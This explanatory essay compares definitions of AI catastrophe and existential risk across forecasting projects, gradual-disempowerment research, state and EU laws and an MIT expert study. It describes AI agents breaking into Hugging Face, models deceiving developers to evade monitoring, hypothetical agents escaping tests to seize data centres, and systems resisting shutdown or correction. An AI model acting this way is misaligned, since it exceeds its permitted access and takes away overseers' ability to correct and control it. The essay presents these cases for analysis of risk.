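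This treats one death as equivalent to $2.2 million. The LEAP survey's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion works out at $2 billion per death, about 900 times as much. At the Outlook's rate, $100 billion would correspond to about 45,000 deaths. Someone who compared the two projects' results without noticing the different rates could badly misjudge how severe the events were.

The project partly covers what a death count omits, since it includes a separate question about AI-enabled human disempowerment. It also asks the models how the risk depends on AI progress, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The models' median forecast for the highest score in March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a score that, by its own forecast, had only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030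 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The Outlook's 12.3% is close to the median of 10% Kauk got by asking language models AI Impacts' question, although the two questions are very different. AI Impacts' question includes a bloodless takeover and has no deadline, while the Outlook's headline question includes disasters from which humanity recovers and covers only the years to 2100. These differences could cancel out, or models may give about 10% for almost any question about long-run AI catastrophe. The Outlook's models can also look up human forecasts, so their answers are not independent of those forecasts.

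The models' skill on ordinary questions is better supported. According to the institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based partly on conversations with the institute's staff, gives reasons this skill may not carry over to AI risk. Researchers have not shown that models can forecast decades ahead. About a year earlier, the institute had tested the models of the time on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

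The Outlook changes weekly, so its numbers also go out of date quickly. Less than two weeks after the launch, Harford gave the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, but the launch figure was 6%. He may have been looking at a later run.

Harford sees an advantage in asking about smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn something from them about larger risks. If the models gave each of fifty incidents a 20% chance of happening over the next year, about ten should happen. If thirty happened, the models would be underestimating that kind of harm, and there would be some reason to doubt their estimates of larger disasters too. The test would be much less informative about extinction, because a model could predict cyberattacks accurately for years and still be wrong about whether AI will ever be able to kill everyone.

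## Gradual disempowerment

In gradual disempowerment, people hand more and more of the economy, government and culture to AI systems because the systems do the work better or more cheaply, until humans can no longer influence what happens to humanity. No single event marks this loss, whereas most definitions of doom depend on something that happens at a particular time, such as an AI takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, counts deaths within five years.

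Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could permanently disempower humanity and perhaps lead to extinction, even if AI improves only in small steps. They later presented the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their scenario, unlike Carlsmith's, does not require any AI system to seek power.

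### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without people.

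| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend their wages on the products | Companies use AI systems instead, and people have less to spend |
| State | Citizens pay taxes and staff the army, police and civil service | Taxes come from AI profits, and AI systems do the work |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another |

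Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. In the United States, workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. AI might break this pattern if it could do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appeared.

Competition would push people to hand over control to AI even if they preferred to keep it. A company that waited for human approval would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that relied on human soldiers and officials might fall behind its neighbours. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make human workers even less competitive.

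Each change would make the others more likely. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If this led to looser rules, the companies would profit even more.

The evidence for cultural drift is still slight. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that other companies' models could easily imitate Sydney. This did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it.

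Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's total income grows tenfold. They can buy ten times as much of anything whose price has not changed. But if the price of land rises as fast as the economy, they can afford only a tenth as much land, and they need land to grow food.

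### A state that no longer depends on wages

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on workers and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. If a crackdown on dissent closed universities and drove away skilled people, reducing workers' output by a tenth, the government would lose about $8 billion a year in tax revenue.

Years later, AI systems do most of the work. The government still collects $100 billion, but only $5 billion comes from workers. The same crackdown would now cost it $0.5 billion, while a rule that cut AI companies' profits by a tenth would cost it $9.5 billion. Even well-meaning ministers would have a much stronger financial reason to listen to the companies than to citizens.

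Kulveit and colleagues compare states that rely on AI to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the comparison does not show that AI would end democracy. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and AI could remove all of these needs at once. Soldiers and police officers can also limit a government's power by refusing to fire on a crowd, which automated forces might not do.

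The government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve immediate poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for money instead of funding it through their taxes. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, thinks the payments would also make politics more bitter. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people without jobs would have the time and motive to campaign constantly for a larger share, and that governments might restrict protest to stay in control.

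### Why aligned AI systems might not prevent it

An AI system that does exactly what its user wants can still contribute to an outcome that no user wants. Imagine two competing companies. If both keep humans in charge of important decisions, each earns $10 million. If only one hands those decisions to AI, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $4 million. If both do, each earns $8 million, because the people they laid off buy less.

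An AI adviser that faithfully served either company would recommend replacing its humans, because the company ends up with more money whether its rival keeps its humans ($14 million instead of $10 million) or replaces them ($8 million instead of $4 million). Both companies therefore replace their humans, and each ends up with $8 million when it could have had $10 million. The advisers could propose an agreement to keep humans in charge, but it would work only if the companies could trust each other or someone could enforce it.

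Duvenaud gives clickbait as an everyday example. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is bad, but any who make something better lose their audience. Giving every producer an obedient AI system would not change what the market rewards.

He still considers aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn people about harmful trends and help them coordinate. He does not know whether this help would outweigh the stronger competition. Governments might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and give citizens versions that refuse to help organize effective opposition.

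### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive AI catastrophe is an abrupt event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

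Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have hacked household devices and use them to attack power grids. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they make society so fragile that a modest shock it might once have contained spreads from one system to the next.

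Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect can be irreversible. Her scenario ends in collapse, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with a booming economy and an efficient government that no longer serve people. A forecaster who counted only collapses would miss the second scenario.

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". His definition can still accommodate a slow process if there is a last moment at which people could have recovered, even if nobody notices it pass. Greaves's expected-value definition can also cover a slow process, provided that one judges it as a whole. Suppose that fifty setbacks each remove 5% of whatever expected value the future still has. The fraction left is

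0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The process has destroyed about 92% of the future's expected value, which exceeds even Greaves's 90% threshold, although no single setback came close to that threshold.

### The line between existential and ordinary harms

People usually separate existential risks from the social harms of AI by scope and severity. In a 2023 CNN interview, Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, were different from his own and not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, a harm can belong to both categories. The loss of a thousand jobs is an ordinary harm in a society that can absorb it, but it could also be one of many losses that together make recovery impossible. People who work on present harms may therefore also be reducing existential risk.

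However, if almost any harm could contribute to an existential catastrophe, the label "existential" would barely distinguish one harm from another. Kasirzadeh avoids this problem by including only social risks that could have significant systemic effects. But she does not say how much damage would be critical, which makes her hypothesis hard to test. For example, a society that survives ten years of disruption might be resilient or close to collapse.

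The lack of a single cause also changes what people can do about the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford basic necessities. On this path there may be no faulty system for engineers to repair. Much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

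### What Duvenaud's 85% refers to

Public lists of p(doom) figures put Duvenaud at 85%. The number comes from the title of an April 2025 podcast episode, Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, which does not define doom. Four months later, Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the chance of doom at 70–80%, and that by doom he meant a world in 2100 where "almost everything that I value has been destroyed".

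This event does not require extinction. "Maybe we're not literally dead," he said, giving the example of people forced to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. It also does not have to happen gradually. Wiblin asked him to divide the probability between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only a total. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence before a faster takeover. Neither 85% nor 70–80% is therefore his probability of gradual disempowerment.

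Most of Duvenaud's p(doom) depends on a value judgement. He expects competition to replace humans with beings that care about growth and little else. When Wiblin asked what his p(doom) would be if he considered a future full of competing, intelligent beings good, he said only 5–10%, for the chance that one unchallengeable power would impose the wrong values forever. At least 60 percentage points of his estimate therefore come from futures that someone with different values might welcome. He admits that his view is partly personal, since he would almost count the death of his family and most of humanity as doom even if their successors led wonderful lives.

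In a 2024 post quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Andrew Critch put an "additional 50%" on a narrower event, in which humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, for instance through pollution, resource depletion or war. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points on the loss of control happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. A forecast of catastrophe by 2040 would include most of this risk if the catastrophe is the loss of control, but not if it is the death of the last human.

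### Whether people would notice and change course

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that their scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People respond to what they think is happening, and their response can change the outcome. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People who expected AI to make them powerless might likewise organize against it and prove the prediction wrong.

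Jedlička is right that neither scenario shows how strong such resistance would be. But Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways of resisting, including regulation, taxes on AI profits and faster democratic decisions, and they think it is still possible to intervene. They doubt whether these measures would last. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might grow more slowly than its rivals, so the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people had the least say.

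The warning signs might also come late. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI steadily takes over the remaining human tasks. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Voters who judged AI by their pay would see little reason to object until they had lost much of their bargaining power.

The public might see the danger and still fail to stop it. Duvenaud points out that many people saw the First World War coming. The public might also stop wanting to resist. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he considers why aligning AI with human interests could become unpopular. People who admired AI systems, or had close relationships with them, might come to see a preference for humans as prejudice.

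MacInnes and colleagues argued in 2024 that competition forces states to adopt whatever makes them powerful, whether or not it is good for their people. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped organize, another researcher replied with a game-theory model that had a stable outcome in which two rival powers continued to spend heavily on their citizens' welfare. The model is evidence against the claim that competition must eliminate such spending, but it covers only two powers. Welfare also doesn't guarantee influence, since a government can feed people well and still ignore their votes.

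Resistance might not make the future safer. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". His criticism gives more reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed than to conclude that everything would turn out well.

### Whether ownership would protect people

If humans own the AI systems, the profits should go to humans. People might then lose their jobs and still be richer than ever. Some economists would add that people could remain employable, because there is always more useful work to do at some wage. Duvenaud replies that the wage might be too low to live on, or that employing people might not be worth the trouble, just as companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

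He is also unsure that human ownership would last. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the wealth it created went to other people. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Humans who owned an economy they neither ran nor understood might lose control of it in a similar way, especially if AI systems increasingly wrote and enforced the laws that protected human property.

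Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after they lost their dominance, which makes the historical comparison less alarming. Humans might also need only a small share of the economy. If it grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of it would equal today's entire economy. Duvenaud accepts that people might keep a small share forever and calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of his argument. He worries that the land and energy that supported one family could eventually support millions of digital minds, and that letting the family keep those resources would come to seem selfish.

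Ownership also does not protect the many people who have little to sell except their labour. If machines replaced that labour, these people would depend on the state or on the generosity of the machines' owners.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

A slow loss of influence is existential only if people can't reverse it, and over decades they would have many chances to try. If people who had lost control had a 20% chance of regaining it in each decade, their chance of regaining it within a century would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The loss would be permanent only if the chance of recovery fell almost to zero and stayed there.

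Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because people would lose the means they have used to correct past mistakes. Workers whom nobody needs cannot strike effectively, and protesters may achieve little against an automated police force that can predict their plans. Even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, but an automated state might not depend on people in this way. Their argument explains how the loss could become permanent but does not show that it would, since people might act while they still had some influence.

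Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment weakens people's connection to the state and the army, which makes a coup or an AI takeover easier. That future includes both gradual disempowerment and a takeover, so a forecaster who added their probabilities would count it twice.

People might remain comfortable even if they were permanently disempowered. Whether such an outcome counts as "doom" was also disputed after Christiano's estimates. Kulveit and colleagues consider even prosperous disempowerment an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

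"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes detecting the process early by tracking workers' share of income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Deger Turan, a co-author who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, is helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Such measures could show that people were losing influence, but even a fall in workers' share of income from 60% to 20% would not show whether people could still regain that influence.

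## AI catastrophes below the existential level

Laws on advanced AI, and some studies of its risks, apply the word "catastrophic" to events far too small to threaten humanity's future. In California, a single incident that seriously injured 51 people could qualify. These definitions affect the debate about p(doom) because "catastrophic", often with a similar percentage attached, can refer to a costly cyberattack or to human extinction.

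### Definitions in law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

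- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law counts an event as a catastrophe only if it involves both the harm and the conduct. The summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the three kinds of conduct side by side, as if any one were enough. Under the law, a model that escaped control but did no damage would not have caused a catastrophe, and neither would a hospital system that killed 60 patients through a simple error.

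New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the law's original term for serious harm with California's "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same thresholds and three kinds of conduct as California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

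The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a "significant impact on the Union market", but sets no numerical threshold for that impact. The examples in Recital 110 range from major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors to the spread of false or discriminatory content.

Companies can comply with this part of the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign promise to keep systemic risks "acceptable" and must always assess four of them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They therefore have to consider loss of control regardless of how many deaths they expect it to cause.

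The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the only one of these laws that defines existential risk. U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act's examples of threats include nuclear war, severe pandemics, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies, which would cover AI.

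The Act defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom or Ord does. It would classify a permanent worldwide dictatorship as only a global catastrophe, the same category as a pandemic from which the world recovered in ten years.

### The thresholds side by side

Risk researchers have set their own thresholds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause harm at different levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The table compares this threshold with the legal definitions and those of several forecasters.

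| Definition | Deaths | Money | Must the harm be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | No |
| EU, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | No |
| Carlsmith, damage premise | No figure | More than $1 trillion | No |
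| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity within five years | No figure | No |
| US Act of 2022, global catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, extinction | All but 5,000 people | No figure | No, though recovery would be unlikely |
| US Act of 2022, existential risk | Everyone | No figure | Yes, because extinction is permanent |
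| Ord, existential catastrophe | No figure | No figure | Yes |

When a definition has two thresholds, meeting either is enough, and one may be much easier to reach than the other. California's financial threshold works out to $20 million for each death or serious injury in its casualty threshold. For Saeri and colleagues, the ratio is only $100,000 per death, so an AI disaster would probably pass their financial threshold of $100 billion long before it had killed a million people. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at roughly $170 billion, so a hurricane of that size would count as a catastrophe on the experts' scale.

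### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with participants from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

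For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
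| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap below the catastrophic level on this scale. Saeri and colleagues had planned to start that level at $10 billion, but some of the harms in question already cost more than that every year. They raised the threshold and did not fill the gap this created.

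The scale also describes eight other areas of harm, including privacy, infrastructure and democracy. Its catastrophic level includes a collapse of infrastructure that leaves several countries without power, and a worldwide "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are not equally bad, and that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gave the catastrophic level a 10% probability might have been imagining any of these outcomes.

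Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under the same assumption, the figure for AI misalignment, the category closest to Carlsmith's power-seeking systems, fell from about 17% to 9%, and no risk fell below 5%.

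### How the 10% can pass for a p(doom)

The first takeaway on the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks carry at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. The definition of "catastrophic" appears only further down the page. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, used the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds", but also published a summary that gave the definition together with the 10% figure.

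Human extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the study's threshold of one million deaths, and a $100 billion loss could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Someone who had seen only MIT's takeaway could easily but mistakenly conclude that hundreds of experts agreed with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, and even expected it sooner.

The 10% is also a conditional probability, because the experts assumed that nobody would take further measures against AI risks.

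A reader might make a further mistake by combining the 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.90¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. Catastrophes from different risks are likely to be correlated, and the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same disaster accounted for the 10% chance in each of the 18 categories, the combined chance would still be 10%.

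Converting one of these figures into an existential risk requires the probability that a catastrophe of this size becomes existential, which the experts were not asked to estimate. With the 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities, a probability of 1% would imply an existential risk of about 0.2% by 2030, and a probability of 50% would imply almost 11%.

Their estimates may be too high even for the smaller event. Some participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Participants also rated only their own subjects. Forecasters in earlier studies put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but their threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths, which may explain much of the difference.

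The 10% estimate would still matter if it were roughly right. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management standards, including American guidelines for dam safety. Dam failures are worth preventing even though they would not end humanity.

### The Hugging Face break-in on each scale

No one is reported to have died or been seriously injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so on most of the scales the break-in could count as a catastrophe only because of its financial cost.

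California's law lists an autonomous cyberattack by a frontier model as one of the kinds of conduct it covers, but the attack would count as a catastrophe only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage. The same would be true under New York's definition, although that law was not yet in force.

California also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and the break-in does not appear to fit any of them. The other has no minimum harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", but excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Whether the break-in belongs in this category depends on what the agents did and what the test was for, rather than on its consequences.

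The European rules set a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. The results of the break-in look more like those of a cybersecurity breach. Whether the rules apply to a system that a company is still testing is a separate legal question.

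On the Delphi scale, the level of harm depends on the cost. If investigation and repairs came to $20 million, the harm would be "substantial", and at $500 million it would be "severe". But under the privacy criteria, exposing the identifiable data of more than a million people would count as "severe" even if it cost very little.

The remaining definitions are easy to apply to the break-in, which did not kill a tenth of humanity, set back civilization worldwide, or destroy humanity's long-term potential. It also fell far short of Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold, unless it cost more than several major hurricanes. Judged only by its consequences, it was a serious computer crime, but it mattered to people who worry about extinction because they thought it was evidence of how well companies can control their systems.

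### How a smaller harm can relate to an existential one

A smaller AI disaster may be unrelated to existential risk, be an early sign of it, or help cause it. These possibilities call for different responses.

If an AI system acting without supervision stole $2 billion through a flaw in one bank's software, the theft would be a catastrophe under California law. But if any competent thief could have used the same flaw, the theft would be little evidence about whether people can control superintelligence. The bank could fix its software, and the probability of an existential catastrophe would stay about the same.

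A harm is an early sign when it has the same underlying cause as a possible existential catastrophe. Imagine an observer who sees a 20% chance that companies are unable to control their most capable agents. The observer thinks an incident like the Hugging Face break-in has a 60% chance of happening if companies lack this control, and a 10% chance if they have it. After the break-in, the probability that companies lack control rises to

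(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.60

If the observer puts existential risk at 15% without control and 1% with it, the overall estimate rises from 3.8% to 9.4%. It rises because the observer has learned from the incident that the world was probably already more dangerous than they had thought, whether or not the incident also added to the danger. For the same reason, closing the security hole the agents used would prevent a repeat of the incident but do little about the lack of control behind it.

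Someone who thought such a break-in was almost as likely at a company with good control would barely change their estimate. Much of the disagreement over such incidents is about how much less likely good control makes them, and the number of people hurt does not help to resolve it.

A smaller harm counts as a cause of existential catastrophe when it makes one more likely. A cyberattack that shut down power and hospitals for months could leave a government unable to respond to an engineered plague. An AI system that stole money and computing power could later use them to resist shutdown. Many smaller harms might also add up to an existential catastrophe, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk.

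The same event can be both a sign of existential risk and a cause of it. If agents escaped from a test and kept control of a large data centre, the escape would be evidence of poor control and would also give them resources for further attacks. A small disaster might also reduce existential risk by prompting better safeguards, as some forecasters on the LEAP panel expected. A count of AI incidents is therefore a poor measure of existential risk. A rise from ten incidents a year to thirty could consist entirely of unrelated accidents, and a single harmless escape might deserve more attention than all of them.

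### Why lawmakers chose thresholds that people can check

California's legislators did not explain in SB 53's findings why they chose 50 casualties or $1 billion. They probably chose those figures because of how the law uses the definition. The law came out of a dispute over how strictly to regulate AI. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 turned those recommendations into duties for companies, with penalties for breaking them.

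A company can carry out a duty to report incidents only if it can tell when the duty applies. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Investigators can count casualties and estimate damage soon after an incident, but nobody could confirm a permanent loss of humanity's potential by such a deadline.

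There is some direct evidence that California's legislators wanted rules that outsiders could check. When state officials review which developers and models the law covers, they must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who and what is covered, and they must aim for definitions that are simple to apply. These instructions concern who has to obey the law, not how large a catastrophe must be to count, but they fit the same preference.

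A death toll alone does not connect the harm to a company, so the law also requires a single incident, particular conduct and a material contribution. It excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, so a developer would not be responsible merely because a terrorist used its model to find instructions already on an ordinary website. The earlier version of New York's bill had a stricter test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A "material contribution" is easier to show when a model was one of several causes.

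Before an incident, however, a developer has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and neither state gives a minimum probability. One company might consider a 0.1% chance of 51 deaths material, while another might ignore anything below 5%. Large developers in California must publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can at least see and criticize their judgement.

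The federal Act of 2022 can use much vaguer terms because it places duties on government officials, who must assess global catastrophic risks and report to Congress every ten years. They do not have to prove that a particular company caused anything, so they can study extinction before any incident occurs.

The state laws would cover the early stages of many existential catastrophes, since an AI system trying to kill everyone would soon kill more than 50 people. They could also cover a takeover in which no one died, if the system seized more than $1 billion in property. They are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, because there might never be a single incident to report or a single developer to hold responsible.

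## Why forecasters use the existential event, and the objections

Lawmakers set thresholds such as 50 casualties because investigators can check them. People who give a p(doom) usually choose an event that nobody could confirm in time and that might leave no survivors. They defend the choice mainly by citing the size of the loss and the decisions that depend on it.

### The last 1% of humanity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, according to a profile of him on the Effective Altruism Forum. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only the second would end humanity's future. In a paper on population ethics, Rendall quotes an estimate that the second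 war would be "something like a million times worse".

Parfit's ranking depends on how much future lives count and on whether the survivors of the first war would rebuild. The table shows the lives lost at each step, in billions, for an illustrative case with 8 billion people alive now and 800 billion who would live later if civilization continued. A life that never begins counts as a loss.

| Assumptions | From peace to 99% killed | From 99% to 100% killed |
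|---|---|---|
| Future lives count, and the survivors rebuild | 7.9 | 800 |
| Future lives count, but the survivors have only a 10% chance of rebuilding | 728 | 80 |
| Only people alive now count | 7.9 | 0.08 |

Only the first row supports Parfit. In the second row, the war that kills 99% already destroys about 90% of what extinction would destroy, which is enough to meet even Greaves's stricter threshold for an existential catastrophe. This favours the broad definitions of Bostrom and Ord, which include a collapse without recovery, over a definition that covers only extinction. In the third row, extinction is barely worse than the war that kills 99%, so forecasters would have little reason to single it out.

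In 2002, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. When he restated the rule in 2013, he estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save at least 100 million lives on average. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore give priority to reducing the probability of an existential catastrophe.

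The rule has awkward consequences. Someone who followed it strictly would care about a war that killed half of humanity only to the extent that it made an existential catastrophe more likely. They would also need to know how their actions changed the risk, but nobody can detect a change of a millionth of a percentage point in an estimate that, like Ord's, could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

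### No second attempt

People can usually correct a serious mistake, for example by recalling faulty cars or withdrawing unsafe drugs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that AI alignment will not allow such trial and error, because an AI system that had taken control would not let people switch it off or reprogram it. Even if the system's goals seemed right at the start, people might later discover a flaw in them, and a system that resisted correction would go on pursuing those goals.

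This matters for forecasting as well as engineering. An insurer can study past claims before setting a price, but nobody can observe a few existential catastrophes before estimating how likely one is, so forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence.

The argument is weaker if less capable systems fail first and people learn what they need to know from those failures. OpenAI could investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face because the agents had not gained the power to prevent it. A failed takeover attempt likewise leaves people with another chance. The claim that there is only one try therefore applies to the first system capable of taking over, and it matters most if that system differs from earlier ones in a way their failures did not reveal, for instance by behaving well until nobody can stop it.

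### Several paths to one outcome

A single number can cover catastrophes that happen in different ways. Growiec and Prettner show how with a formula for "transformative AI", which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that an AI system in control has the wrong goals from the start, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned system cannot be corrected later. Doom means extinction or permanent disempowerment. If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%, with 12.5% from systems that start with the wrong goals and 6.25% from initially aligned systems that cannot be corrected later.

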